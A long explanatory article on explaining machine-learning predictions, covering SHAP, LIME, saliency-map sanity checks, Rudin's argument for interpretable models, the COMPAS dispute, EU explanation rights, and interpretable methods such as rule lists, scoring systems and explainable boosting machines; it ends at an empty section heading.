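# Explaining black-box predictions: SHAP values, sanity checks for saliency maps, and the case for interpretable models

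## What it means to explain a prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to account for the outputs of predictive models in terms people can understand. A predictive model takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or whether a borrower will repay. The estimate can be accurate even when nobody, including the people who built the model, can say why the model produced it.

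### A loan-scoring model

Lending is a convenient and common example. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* puts credit risk modelling at 54%, just behind fraud detection among the risk and compliance uses of AI.

Suppose a lender holds records of several thousand past loans. For each loan the records give the borrower's income, debt and number of late payments, and whether the borrower defaulted. Income, debt and late payments are *features*, the inputs to the model. *Training* is the process in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Say that training ends with this formula for the percentage chance of default, with debt and income in thousands of dollars:

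risk = 10 + 2 × late payments + 0.5 × debt − 0.1 × income

An applicant with three late payments, $20,000 of debt and an income of $60,000 gets 10 + 6 + 10 − 6, which is a predicted 20% chance of default. (A real lender would more likely pass such a sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%, but the arithmetic is easier to see without it.)

The loan formula can be checked by anyone who can multiply, but many models in use are far harder to follow. A *black box* is a model whose workings are hidden. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions whose owners keep them secret. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, can have millions of weights and is a black box of the first kind even if every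 number in it is public. The loan formula would become the second kind if a vendor sold it to the lender and withheld the coefficients. Rudin's real example of secrecy is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the owner published it.

### What an explanation is an explanation of

An *interpretable model* is one whose form its builders have restricted so that people can follow how it computes its output. The loan formula and a short list of if-then rules both qualify. Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition is possible, since what people can follow depends on the field they work in. Size also matters. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, no reader can follow a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can look up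 every weight.

A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, makes the same distinction between "ante-hoc" (built in) and "post-hoc" (after the fact) explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now among the most popular post-hoc methods. It starts from the premise, which SHAP's critics share, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, and a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because the stand-in may not match it.

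An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, stresses that an explanation can have one property without the other. When a heatmap highlights an odd part of an image, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong thing or the explanation method misdescribed a sound model. A sensible-looking heatmap does not show that either is sound, because a flawed model and a flawed method can together produce one.

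Explanations also differ in whether they describe the whole model or a single prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows this with linear models, and the loan formula also illustrates it. The coefficient 2 describes how the whole model treats late payments. For the applicant above, the natural measure of the contribution of late payments is the coefficient times the value, 2 × 3, or 6 percentage points. An applicant with no late payments gets 0 points from the same feature, although it has the largest coefficient in the formula. As Chen and colleagues point out, the contribution also depends on the comparison chosen. The 6 points are relative to someone who has never paid late. Relative to an average applicant with one late payment, the contribution is 4 points, although the prediction is still 20%.

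Other tools explain the model as a whole, and two of them are among the five widely used methods in *XAI-Arena* (2026). Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to overall accuracy by shuffling its values among the examples and seeing how far accuracy falls. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change as one feature changes. Either would interest a regulator examining the lender, but a refused applicant would learn little from them about her own case.

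An explanation of a prediction describes how the model works, which may differ from how the world works. The loan formula may give late payments a heavy weight even if they don't cause default, since both may result from a lost job that the records never mention. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly warns clinical researchers that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something unmeasured rather than a direct cause. Rudin finds the word "explanation" misleading, partly because in this literature it means an account of how a model works, and readers can easily take it to mean an account of how things happen.

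### Attributions, gradients and saliency maps

An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. For the loan applicant, one attribution is +6 for late payments, +10 for debt and −6 for income, on top of the formula's starting value of 10. This formula is simple enough that we can read the shares off directly. In a model where the effect of debt depends on income, the shares are not obvious. SHAP calculates each feature's share by averaging its contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

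Many other methods rely on the *gradient*, which is the change in output per small change in an input. In the loan formula the gradient for debt is 0.5 for everyone, so another $1,000 of debt always adds half a percentage point. In a neural network the gradient varies from case to case, so it describes the model's behavior only near one case. A gradient can also miss the input that mattered most. If a model's risk estimate rises with debt up to $50,000 and then levels off, the gradient for debt is zero for an applicant who owes $80,000, even if debt accounts for most of her score.

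When the input is an image, each pixel is a feature, so a table of attributions could have several hundred thousand numbers, too many to read. A *saliency map* instead shows the attributions as an image the same size as the input, with the pixels that mattered shown brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examines several versions. The simplest plots the gradient at each pixel, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Others average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, or add it up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

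Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", to explain one prediction of any model whose inputs a user can vary. The method makes many copies of the input with parts missing (words deleted from a document, patches of a photograph greyed out) and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and keeps only a few terms, whose coefficients are the explanation. LIME only queries the model, so it needs no gradients and also works on proprietary models. But the linear model is accurate at best for inputs close to the original, and if the output of the model being explained is highly nonlinear even there, a faithful linear model may not exist.

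### What people want explanations for

One use of explanations is finding errors in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it scored 94% on posts held back from training. Using LIME, they found that some predictions rested on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. On a new set of religious and atheist websites, the classifier scored 57.3%, not much better than chance. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second version, which did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Someone choosing by accuracy on the original test would have picked the first classifier, even though it did worse on the websites. Non-specialists recruited online usually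 picked the second after comparing explanations from both.

Detecting that a model relies on an irrelevant cue is a special case of this, and the best-known demonstration comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same ten pictures both times, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not for most of it. Rudin cites a similar case from medicine, in which Zech and colleagues' neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in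 X-ray images. The word labels the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the medical content of the image.

A refused applicant, by contrast, wants to know what to change. If the lender turns down anyone above 19.5%, the applicant in the example would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a minimal change to the input that would reverse the outcome.

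Lenders and public bodies also use explanations to justify decisions, sometimes under legal pressure. Chen and colleagues mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and the notices that lenders send to refused applicants under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it is used to justify a decision. People trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation, according to research that Dembinsky and colleagues review. Rudin adds that the European rules leave it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate or faithful to the model.

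Finally, scientists explain models to learn about the world. For instance, they might train a model to predict which tumours respond to a drug, then look at which genes the predictions depended on. A literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) returned 1,151 scientific articles, of which 56 used explanations to form new hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP. The search terms included "SHAP", which must have raised the last figure somewhat. This is also the most ambitious use of explanations, because what a model depends on can differ from how the world works.

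An explanation that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by running two versions of SHAP on two tasks. One version credits only the features the model uses, while the other also credits features correlated with them. For the first task, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They then ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that credits only used features. This is expected, because changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change its output.

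The second task used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, so the right answer was known. The version that spreads credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40. The model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and a dropped gene may be the one that affects the response. Crediting features the model doesn't use can therefore help in a search for causes, even though it is a fault when advising a borrower. The lending test was also limited. It measured changes in the model's score, and the features included age, which applicants can't change, so knowing what drives a score may not tell them what to do about it.

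### Current use and the three central papers

SHAP and gradient-based methods appear often in recent surveys of explanation tools. Among the healthcare user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), SHAP was the most common method, with 17 studies, followed by the saliency method GradCAM with 7. Of the 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 mentioned SHAP, 7 LIME and 6 methods based on gradients. These counts come from people already interested in explanation, so they don't measure what share of all deployed models come with an explanation.

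Three papers published within about two years set the terms of the debate over these tools. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods share one mathematical form, and that only one way of assigning values within that form meets three conditions they thought desirable. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Rudin argued in a 2018 preprint, published as a journal article in 2019, that for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

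## Deciding whether to use a black box at all

Before choosing a method for explaining a black box, a lender or a hospital can ask whether it needs the black box. Rudin has yet to meet a high-stakes decision that requires one. Her argument is mainly about such decisions, which deeply affect people's lives, and about troubleshooting, which means finding out what is wrong with a model. Film recommendations fall outside it. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

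1. In a high-stakes decision, the people involved need to know how the model reached its output.
2. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model or leave out too much, and readers often can't tell when it does.
3. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation itself.
4. For most high-stakes problems, somebody can build an interpretable model that predicts about as well as the black box.
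5. So for these decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

The claim about accuracy matters most. If interpretable models were much less accurate, a hospital would have to weigh additional missed diagnoses against the benefits of understanding the model. It faces little tradeoff if they are as accurate as black boxes.

### Whether a black box predicts better

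Rudin calls it a myth that more complex models are necessarily more accurate. She criticises a chart that DARPA, the US defence research agency, published in 2016 for its explainable AI programme. The chart shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it is not based on data and its axes have no units.

Some of her own evidence comes from her work, starting in 2007, on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City's electrical grid. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved more when power engineers read the simpler models and pointed out problems in the data, which the team then corrected. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit, because no one corrects the data during the comparison.

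Rudin has made the accuracy claim in broader and narrower forms. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, wrote that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrowed the claim to most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Outcomes are noisy when identical inputs can lead to different results, as when two borrowers have the same records and only one repays. Rudin acknowledges in the 2025 essay that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing, where there is little noise (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair).

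Noise lets many different models predict about equally well. Rudin calls this collection of models the *Rashomon set* and argues that a large set probably contains a simple one. Credit and bail decisions are good examples of such noisy problems. A hospital has less reason to expect a simple model to match a black box at reading X-rays, because that is an image problem. Still, Rudin points to image classifiers with some interpretability built in that come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones.

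### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin would object to explaining a black box even if it were more accurate than an interpretable model, because "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and if people could understand it, nobody would need the black box. So an explanation of a model too complicated to understand must differ from it somewhere. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin argues that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the black box itself.

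The first part of this argument applies only to a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to copy a complex one. Many explanations describe only part of how a model works but can still be true. With the loan formula, the statement "three late payments added 6 points to this applicant's risk" is exactly true, even though nobody could use it to work out another applicant's score. For a black box, somebody still has to find out whether such a statement is true.

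The 90% figure also doesn't distinguish between how often a surrogate gives the right output and how often it gives the right reason. A lender that can query the black box can easily catch wrong outputs by running both models on the applicant's record and discarding the explanation if their outputs differ. Wrong reasons are harder to catch because they can occur even when the outputs match.

Suppose a risk score flags everyone with four or more past arrests and uses no other information, and that 80% of people in one neighbourhood have that many arrests, compared with 20% in another of equal size. A surrogate model that flags everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second agrees with the score 80% of the time. Even when they agree, the surrogate's reason is false, because the score doesn't use neighbourhood. Someone could discover this by changing the neighbourhood in a record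 and seeing that the score stays the same, but they would need access to the score.

A black box can deserve trust even if its explanations don't. A lender might trust a model because it has predicted well on thousands of new loans. Rudin's argument therefore leaves open the option of using the black box without explanations and relying on testing. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs because trials showed they worked, before anyone knew how. But testing can miss problems. The newsgroup classifier did well on held-back posts and then poorly on new websites. A refused applicant also can't learn anything about her own case from good average results.

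### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret risk score that US courts use, is Rudin's main example of an unfaithful explanation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias without being able to see its formula. According to Rudin, the reporters built a linear model of the scores that depended on race, and then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history.

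Rudin thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, and suggests that the same error was the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its risk estimate drops steeply through a person's twenties and then levels off, a straight line can't follow the curve. Where race is correlated with age, a linear model may then use race to compensate for the poor fit. So COMPAS may make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't claim that this is so, and outsiders will find it hard to settle as long as the formula stays secret.

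ProPublica also compared error rates for Black and white defendants, and her criticism doesn't apply to that comparison, which doesn't depend on the linear model. A score can burden one group more than another without using race. The linear model could not establish how COMPAS arrives at its scores, but that doesn't settle whether the scores are fair.

Judges also have to combine the score with what they know from elsewhere. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. With an open formula, they could see the omission and sometimes work out how much to adjust for it. For example, a loan officer who learns that an applicant is about to earn $10,000 more can see from the loan formula that this lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. If the formula is secret, the officer has to guess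 the adjustment and may count a factor that the score already includes.

Mistakes in the data are another problem. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people enter in a survey. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

so about 73% of forms contain a mistake. Rudin puts it more cautiously, as more than one in two. With three entries the figure would be about 3%, and a short rule list using only age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

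The 1% error rate is an assumption. Errors may cluster on a few carelessly completed forms, leaving more of the others clean, and many errors won't change a decision. But Rudin reports that typing errors sometimes determine bail decisions. The arithmetic is an argument for fewer inputs rather than for interpretability, since an interpretable model with 130 inputs would suffer just as many typing errors. With an open model, however, defendants or their lawyers could redo the model's calculation and find the mistake. Adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box doesn't let them do this, and Rudin points out that it leaves whoever maintains the system with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

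### Whether a simplified account is good enough

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows saliency maps that highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the photograph mattered but not how the network used them.

Some philosophers reply that science often explains things by leaving out details, and even by deliberately getting some of them wrong. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that an explanation model computes a different function from the black box and reproduces its outputs imperfectly, but denies that this rules out understanding. He is answering what he considers the best version of the case against post-hoc methods, which holds that an explanation with both properties probably gives no significant understanding.

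Fleisher's leading example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as though they never interact. A more complicated equation that accounts for their interactions is accurate in more circumstances. But a student who learns the simple law still learns something about gases, because in many circumstances the interactions hardly affect the pressure. His other example is further from reality. To explain why vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model shows how a habit of returning favours can spread.

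A deliberate falsehood of this kind is an *idealization*, and Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models work in the same way. They are simple enough to read, and by giving unimportant features a weight of exactly zero, or greying out parts of a photograph, they show that those parts made no real difference, much as the gas law does by leaving out interactions between molecules. They also consider only small changes to one case, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds similarly to Rudin's claim that such explanations "must be wrong", arguing that scientists have not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, so the task is to separate useful idealizations from deceptive explanations.

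Babic and colleagues took the opposite view in 2021, writing about AI in health care. In a passage that Fleisher quotes, they call the apparent advantage of explainability "fool's gold". They argue that a reason an algorithm generates after making a prediction may not be the actual reason for it. Doctors who accept that reason may only think they understand the model better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

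Fleisher answers the charge that this must always happen, but not the charge that it often does. Physicists know roughly where the gas law fails because they can compare it with real gases. Fleisher agrees that explanation models need the same kind of support, and admits that in many uses they may not have it yet. LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same prediction, and some methods can be deliberately manipulated. Philosophers also disagree about whether the false parts of an idealization contribute to understanding or only make the true parts easier to work with.

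A lender can replace its model with one that is easier to understand, which nobody can do with a gas, and this difference supports Rudin's position. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, there is little reason to rely on an idealized account of the black box, and Fleisher grants that there is then strong reason to use the interpretable model. His defence of idealized accounts matters most where no such model is available.

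A rough explanation is also more useful to engineers than to applicants, because an engineer can treat it as a hint about where to look next and then test it. Fleisher says that when a lender gives a reason to justify a refusal, the reason has to be true. If the lender blames low income but the decision was based on something else, the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation.

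### Why organisations still choose black boxes

Rudin concedes that there are real obstacles to replacing black boxes, and she sees no way around one of them, profit, without new policy. A company that charges for each prediction may have nothing left to sell once customers can do the calculation themselves. The same company may not be responsible for its errors. If someone mistypes an entry in a risk score, a prisoner may serve years too long while the company that designed the score loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

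Another defence of secrecy is that it stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming is probably badly designed, since raising one's credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. This reply is less convincing for features that are only correlated with repayment than for those that affect it, such as debt. If people who apply on weekday mornings happened to default less often, others could apply then too without becoming any more likely to repay.

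Interpretable models also take more work. Training a model is usually a harder computational problem when the model must be small or simple, and experts in the field have to help decide what counts as interpretable. Many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models, partly because universities now teach deep learning and neglect the alternatives. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs the expense of the analysts' time. This argument is more convincing for a national bail system than for a small lender.

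Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. To keep people building such models, creators could receive a lump sum, and the public could then use the models freely. The weaker would allow black boxes but require organisations that introduce them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

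Both depend on an honest search for alternatives. Failing to find a good interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists, and a company with a black box to sell has a reason not to look hard. Rudin complains that researchers tune rival methods badly so that their own look better, and companies would face the same temptation. A ban would also need a legal definition of "interpretable", although Rudin doubts any definition can serve every field. She accepts that a ban could discourage companies from useful work if legislators applied it too broadly.

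### What European law requires

The European Union's two main rules on this subject give people a right to an explanation after a decision. Neither requires organisations to use a particular kind of model or to report on the alternatives.

The older rule, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation takes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The practical meaning of this right was unclear until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

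The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain how the company had reached the score, but the company gave her no further information. A Vienna court later had to enforce the ruling and saw clear signs that what the company had told her was also false. The information she received showed her to have very good credit, while the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay for the contract. Rudin worries about this kind of mismatch between explanation and model.

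The Vienna court's own expert said the company should disclose the data it used, the formula, the value it gave the woman it scored for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the company's account.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The words "actually applied" partly address Rudin's complaint about the rules, because they make it hard to defend a plausible account of some other procedure. But the phrase doesn't specify how closely an approximation such as a LIME model has to match the original.

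The judges also held that a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This affects interpretable models too. A lender could probably build an adequate explanation around the three-feature loan formula, but a formula with hundreds of terms would need a summary, which can mislead.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that a company could tell people how much different data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Rudin doubts that such explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, and another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which change would be easier for the applicant,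 and she may not know until she tries.

The ruling comes closer to Rudin's position on secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore examine a secret score even if the applicant never sees the formula. National law can't deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

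This right remains in force but could change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement had delayed a vote on the package from 29 June.

The newer rule, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, except those for critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision made using one of these systems can ask the organisation that took the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

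Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR in one respect, because it can apply even when a human takes the final decision. The Act's preamble, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, so a bank can't escape the duty just by having an employee approve each score. But Article 86 covers the system's role in the procedure, whereas the GDPR covers the logic of the automated processing, so a bank might comply with Article 86 while revealing less about the model. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

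Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but related parts of the Act have been delayed. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to systems in Annex III only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

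The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so until December 2027 a bank could argue that its credit model is not yet legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore gives applicants no right to an explanation. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have named the right if they had wanted to postpone it. If the decision was fully automated, the applicant can rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

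## Building an interpretable model and comparing its accuracy

An algorithm that only minimises errors has no reason to keep a model small, so people who want a readable model add a penalty for size. For a model made of if-then rules, Rudin minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ (lambda) is the amount of extra training error the builder will accept for one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 33% of cases. Its error plus its penalty is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A fourth rule that lowers the error to 32.5% brings the total to 0.365, so the algorithm leaves it out. If the rule lowered the error to 31.5%, the total would be 0.355 and the algorithm would keep it.

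### A rule list for predicting arrest

Finding the list with the lowest total is hard because there are so many possible lists. Older methods choose one condition at a time and never revise earlier choices, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) finds the best list without trying them all. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. For example, if two rules already misclassify 35% of all cases, no later rule can undo those errors, so every completion will total at least 0.37. If CORELS has already found a list that totals 0.36, it can discard all those completions without checking them.

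CORELS produced this model from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

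Anyone can apply this list and find fault with it. For example, it predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with three prior offences but not for a woman of 20 with the same record. A defence lawyer could quickly spot this oddity and challenge it in court.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) compared such lists with COMPAS. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, with a penalty of 0.005. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation from one part to another. None of eight other methods, including random forests and logistic regression, did better by a statistically significant margin.

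The comparison favours CORELS a little, because its lists were trained on defendants from the same county. The researchers also counted any COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest, which ignores the difference between a 5 and a 10. Still, it's hard to see what most of COMPAS's 130-odd inputs add. Matching COMPAS is also not a high standard, since both methods were wrong about one defendant in three.

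Among defendants who were not rearrested, both methods also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The rule list makes it easier to see how this could happen. No list used race, even when it was available, but the lists count prior offences. Black defendants in the data had 4.4 prior offences on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, not that the lists are fair.

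The guarantee that a list is optimal holds only for the training data, the chosen penalty and the candidate conditions supplied. A different kind of model might still predict better.

### Scoring systems

A rule list gives a yes or no, but a judge or doctor may want a degree of risk. Scoring systems estimate that risk by adding up a few whole-number points. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. RiskSLIM, an algorithm Rudin describes, instead learns the points from data, again with a penalty for each feature it uses. One of its models predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a higher number of arrests, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

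| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a 73.1% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a 26.9% risk. The percentages follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7.

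A shortcut is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its decimal weights. Rudin warns that this tends to give inaccurate models. For example, rounding can turn several weights of 0.4 into zeros, discarding features that matter together. RiskSLIM searches the whole-number weights directly, which is a much harder computation but takes only minutes when the number of features is moderate. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables himself.

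### Explainable boosting machines

Points work well when a feature has a few natural thresholds, but many effects are smoother. The loan formula has a different weakness, because it makes every effect a straight line. A *generalized additive model* replaces each straight line with a curve:

prediction = starting value + curve for feature 1 + curve for feature 2 + …

The debt curve could rise by half a point per $1,000 up to $50,000 and then stay flat. A borrower with $20,000 of debt would get 10 points, as before, and one with $80,000 would get 25 instead of 40. Rudin thinks much of the disagreement about accuracy arises because people who report that simple models do badly have often tried only straight lines. She knows of no model in criminal justice or health care where age should have a straight-line effect.

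An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves by *boosting*, which means adding many small decision trees that each correct some of the error left by the earlier ones. Popular black boxes such as LightGBM and XGBoost also use boosting, but each of their trees can combine several features. Each tree in an EBM uses only one feature, so the trees for debt add up to a single curve that people can plot.

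An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, as *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes. A pairwise term is a table with, say, late payments down the side and income across the top. It could add three points for borrowers with both a low income and several late payments. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model usually adds its terms as log-odds and converts the total to a probability, as the scoring system does.

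Lending is a good test of additive models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead. She reports that it was as accurate as the black boxes, and it won the company's Recognition Prize.

### Prototype networks for images

None of these forms suits photographs, because a rule or curve for a single pixel means nothing. Rudin and her collaborators have built image classifiers that work much as a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing to parts of the bird. During training, a *prototype network* selects parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted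 similarities for each class, and predicts the class with the highest total. The prototypes and similarities are a faithful explanation because the network calculates its prediction from them.

These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks Rudin's collaborators started from, though harder to train. They are only partly interpretable, because the layers that compute the similarity of two patches are as complicated as before. A viewer can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched their colour, texture or lighting.

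### Why an accurate simple model might exist

On the Broward County data, nine quite different methods did about equally well. Rudin thinks this is common. Which models count as about equally good, and so belong to the Rashomon set, depends on the cutoff. In the version that Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, use, a model belongs to the set if

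its error ≤ (1 + ε) × the error of the best model

If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and ε is 0.05, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 34.65% of the time.

Rudin expects a large set of nearly equally accurate models to include a simple one because simple models often lie close to complex ones. Suppose the best model is a wavy curve, and every curve within a certain distance of it predicts nearly as well. If that distance is large enough, one of those curves will be smoother. When the data are noisy, a complex model partly learns the noise and does worse on new borrowers, so the analyst has to choose from simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

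The argument assumes that there is enough noise and that simple models can approximate complex ones. The second assumption can fail even when the data are very noisy. Suppose a disease depends on whether a patient has an odd number of ten genetic variants. This rule is easy to state, but no model that adds up the effects of single variants and pairs can approximate it. Few real outcomes follow such a rule, so the example shows a limit of the argument but doesn't refute it.

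"Simple" in the argument also has a mathematical meaning, such as a curve having fewer bends, so people may still find a simple model hard to read. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may take a long time. The choice among equally accurate models also matters because they can treat the same applicant differently and have different SHAP values, as Li (2026) illustrates with simulated credit scores in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*.

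### Comparisons with boosted trees

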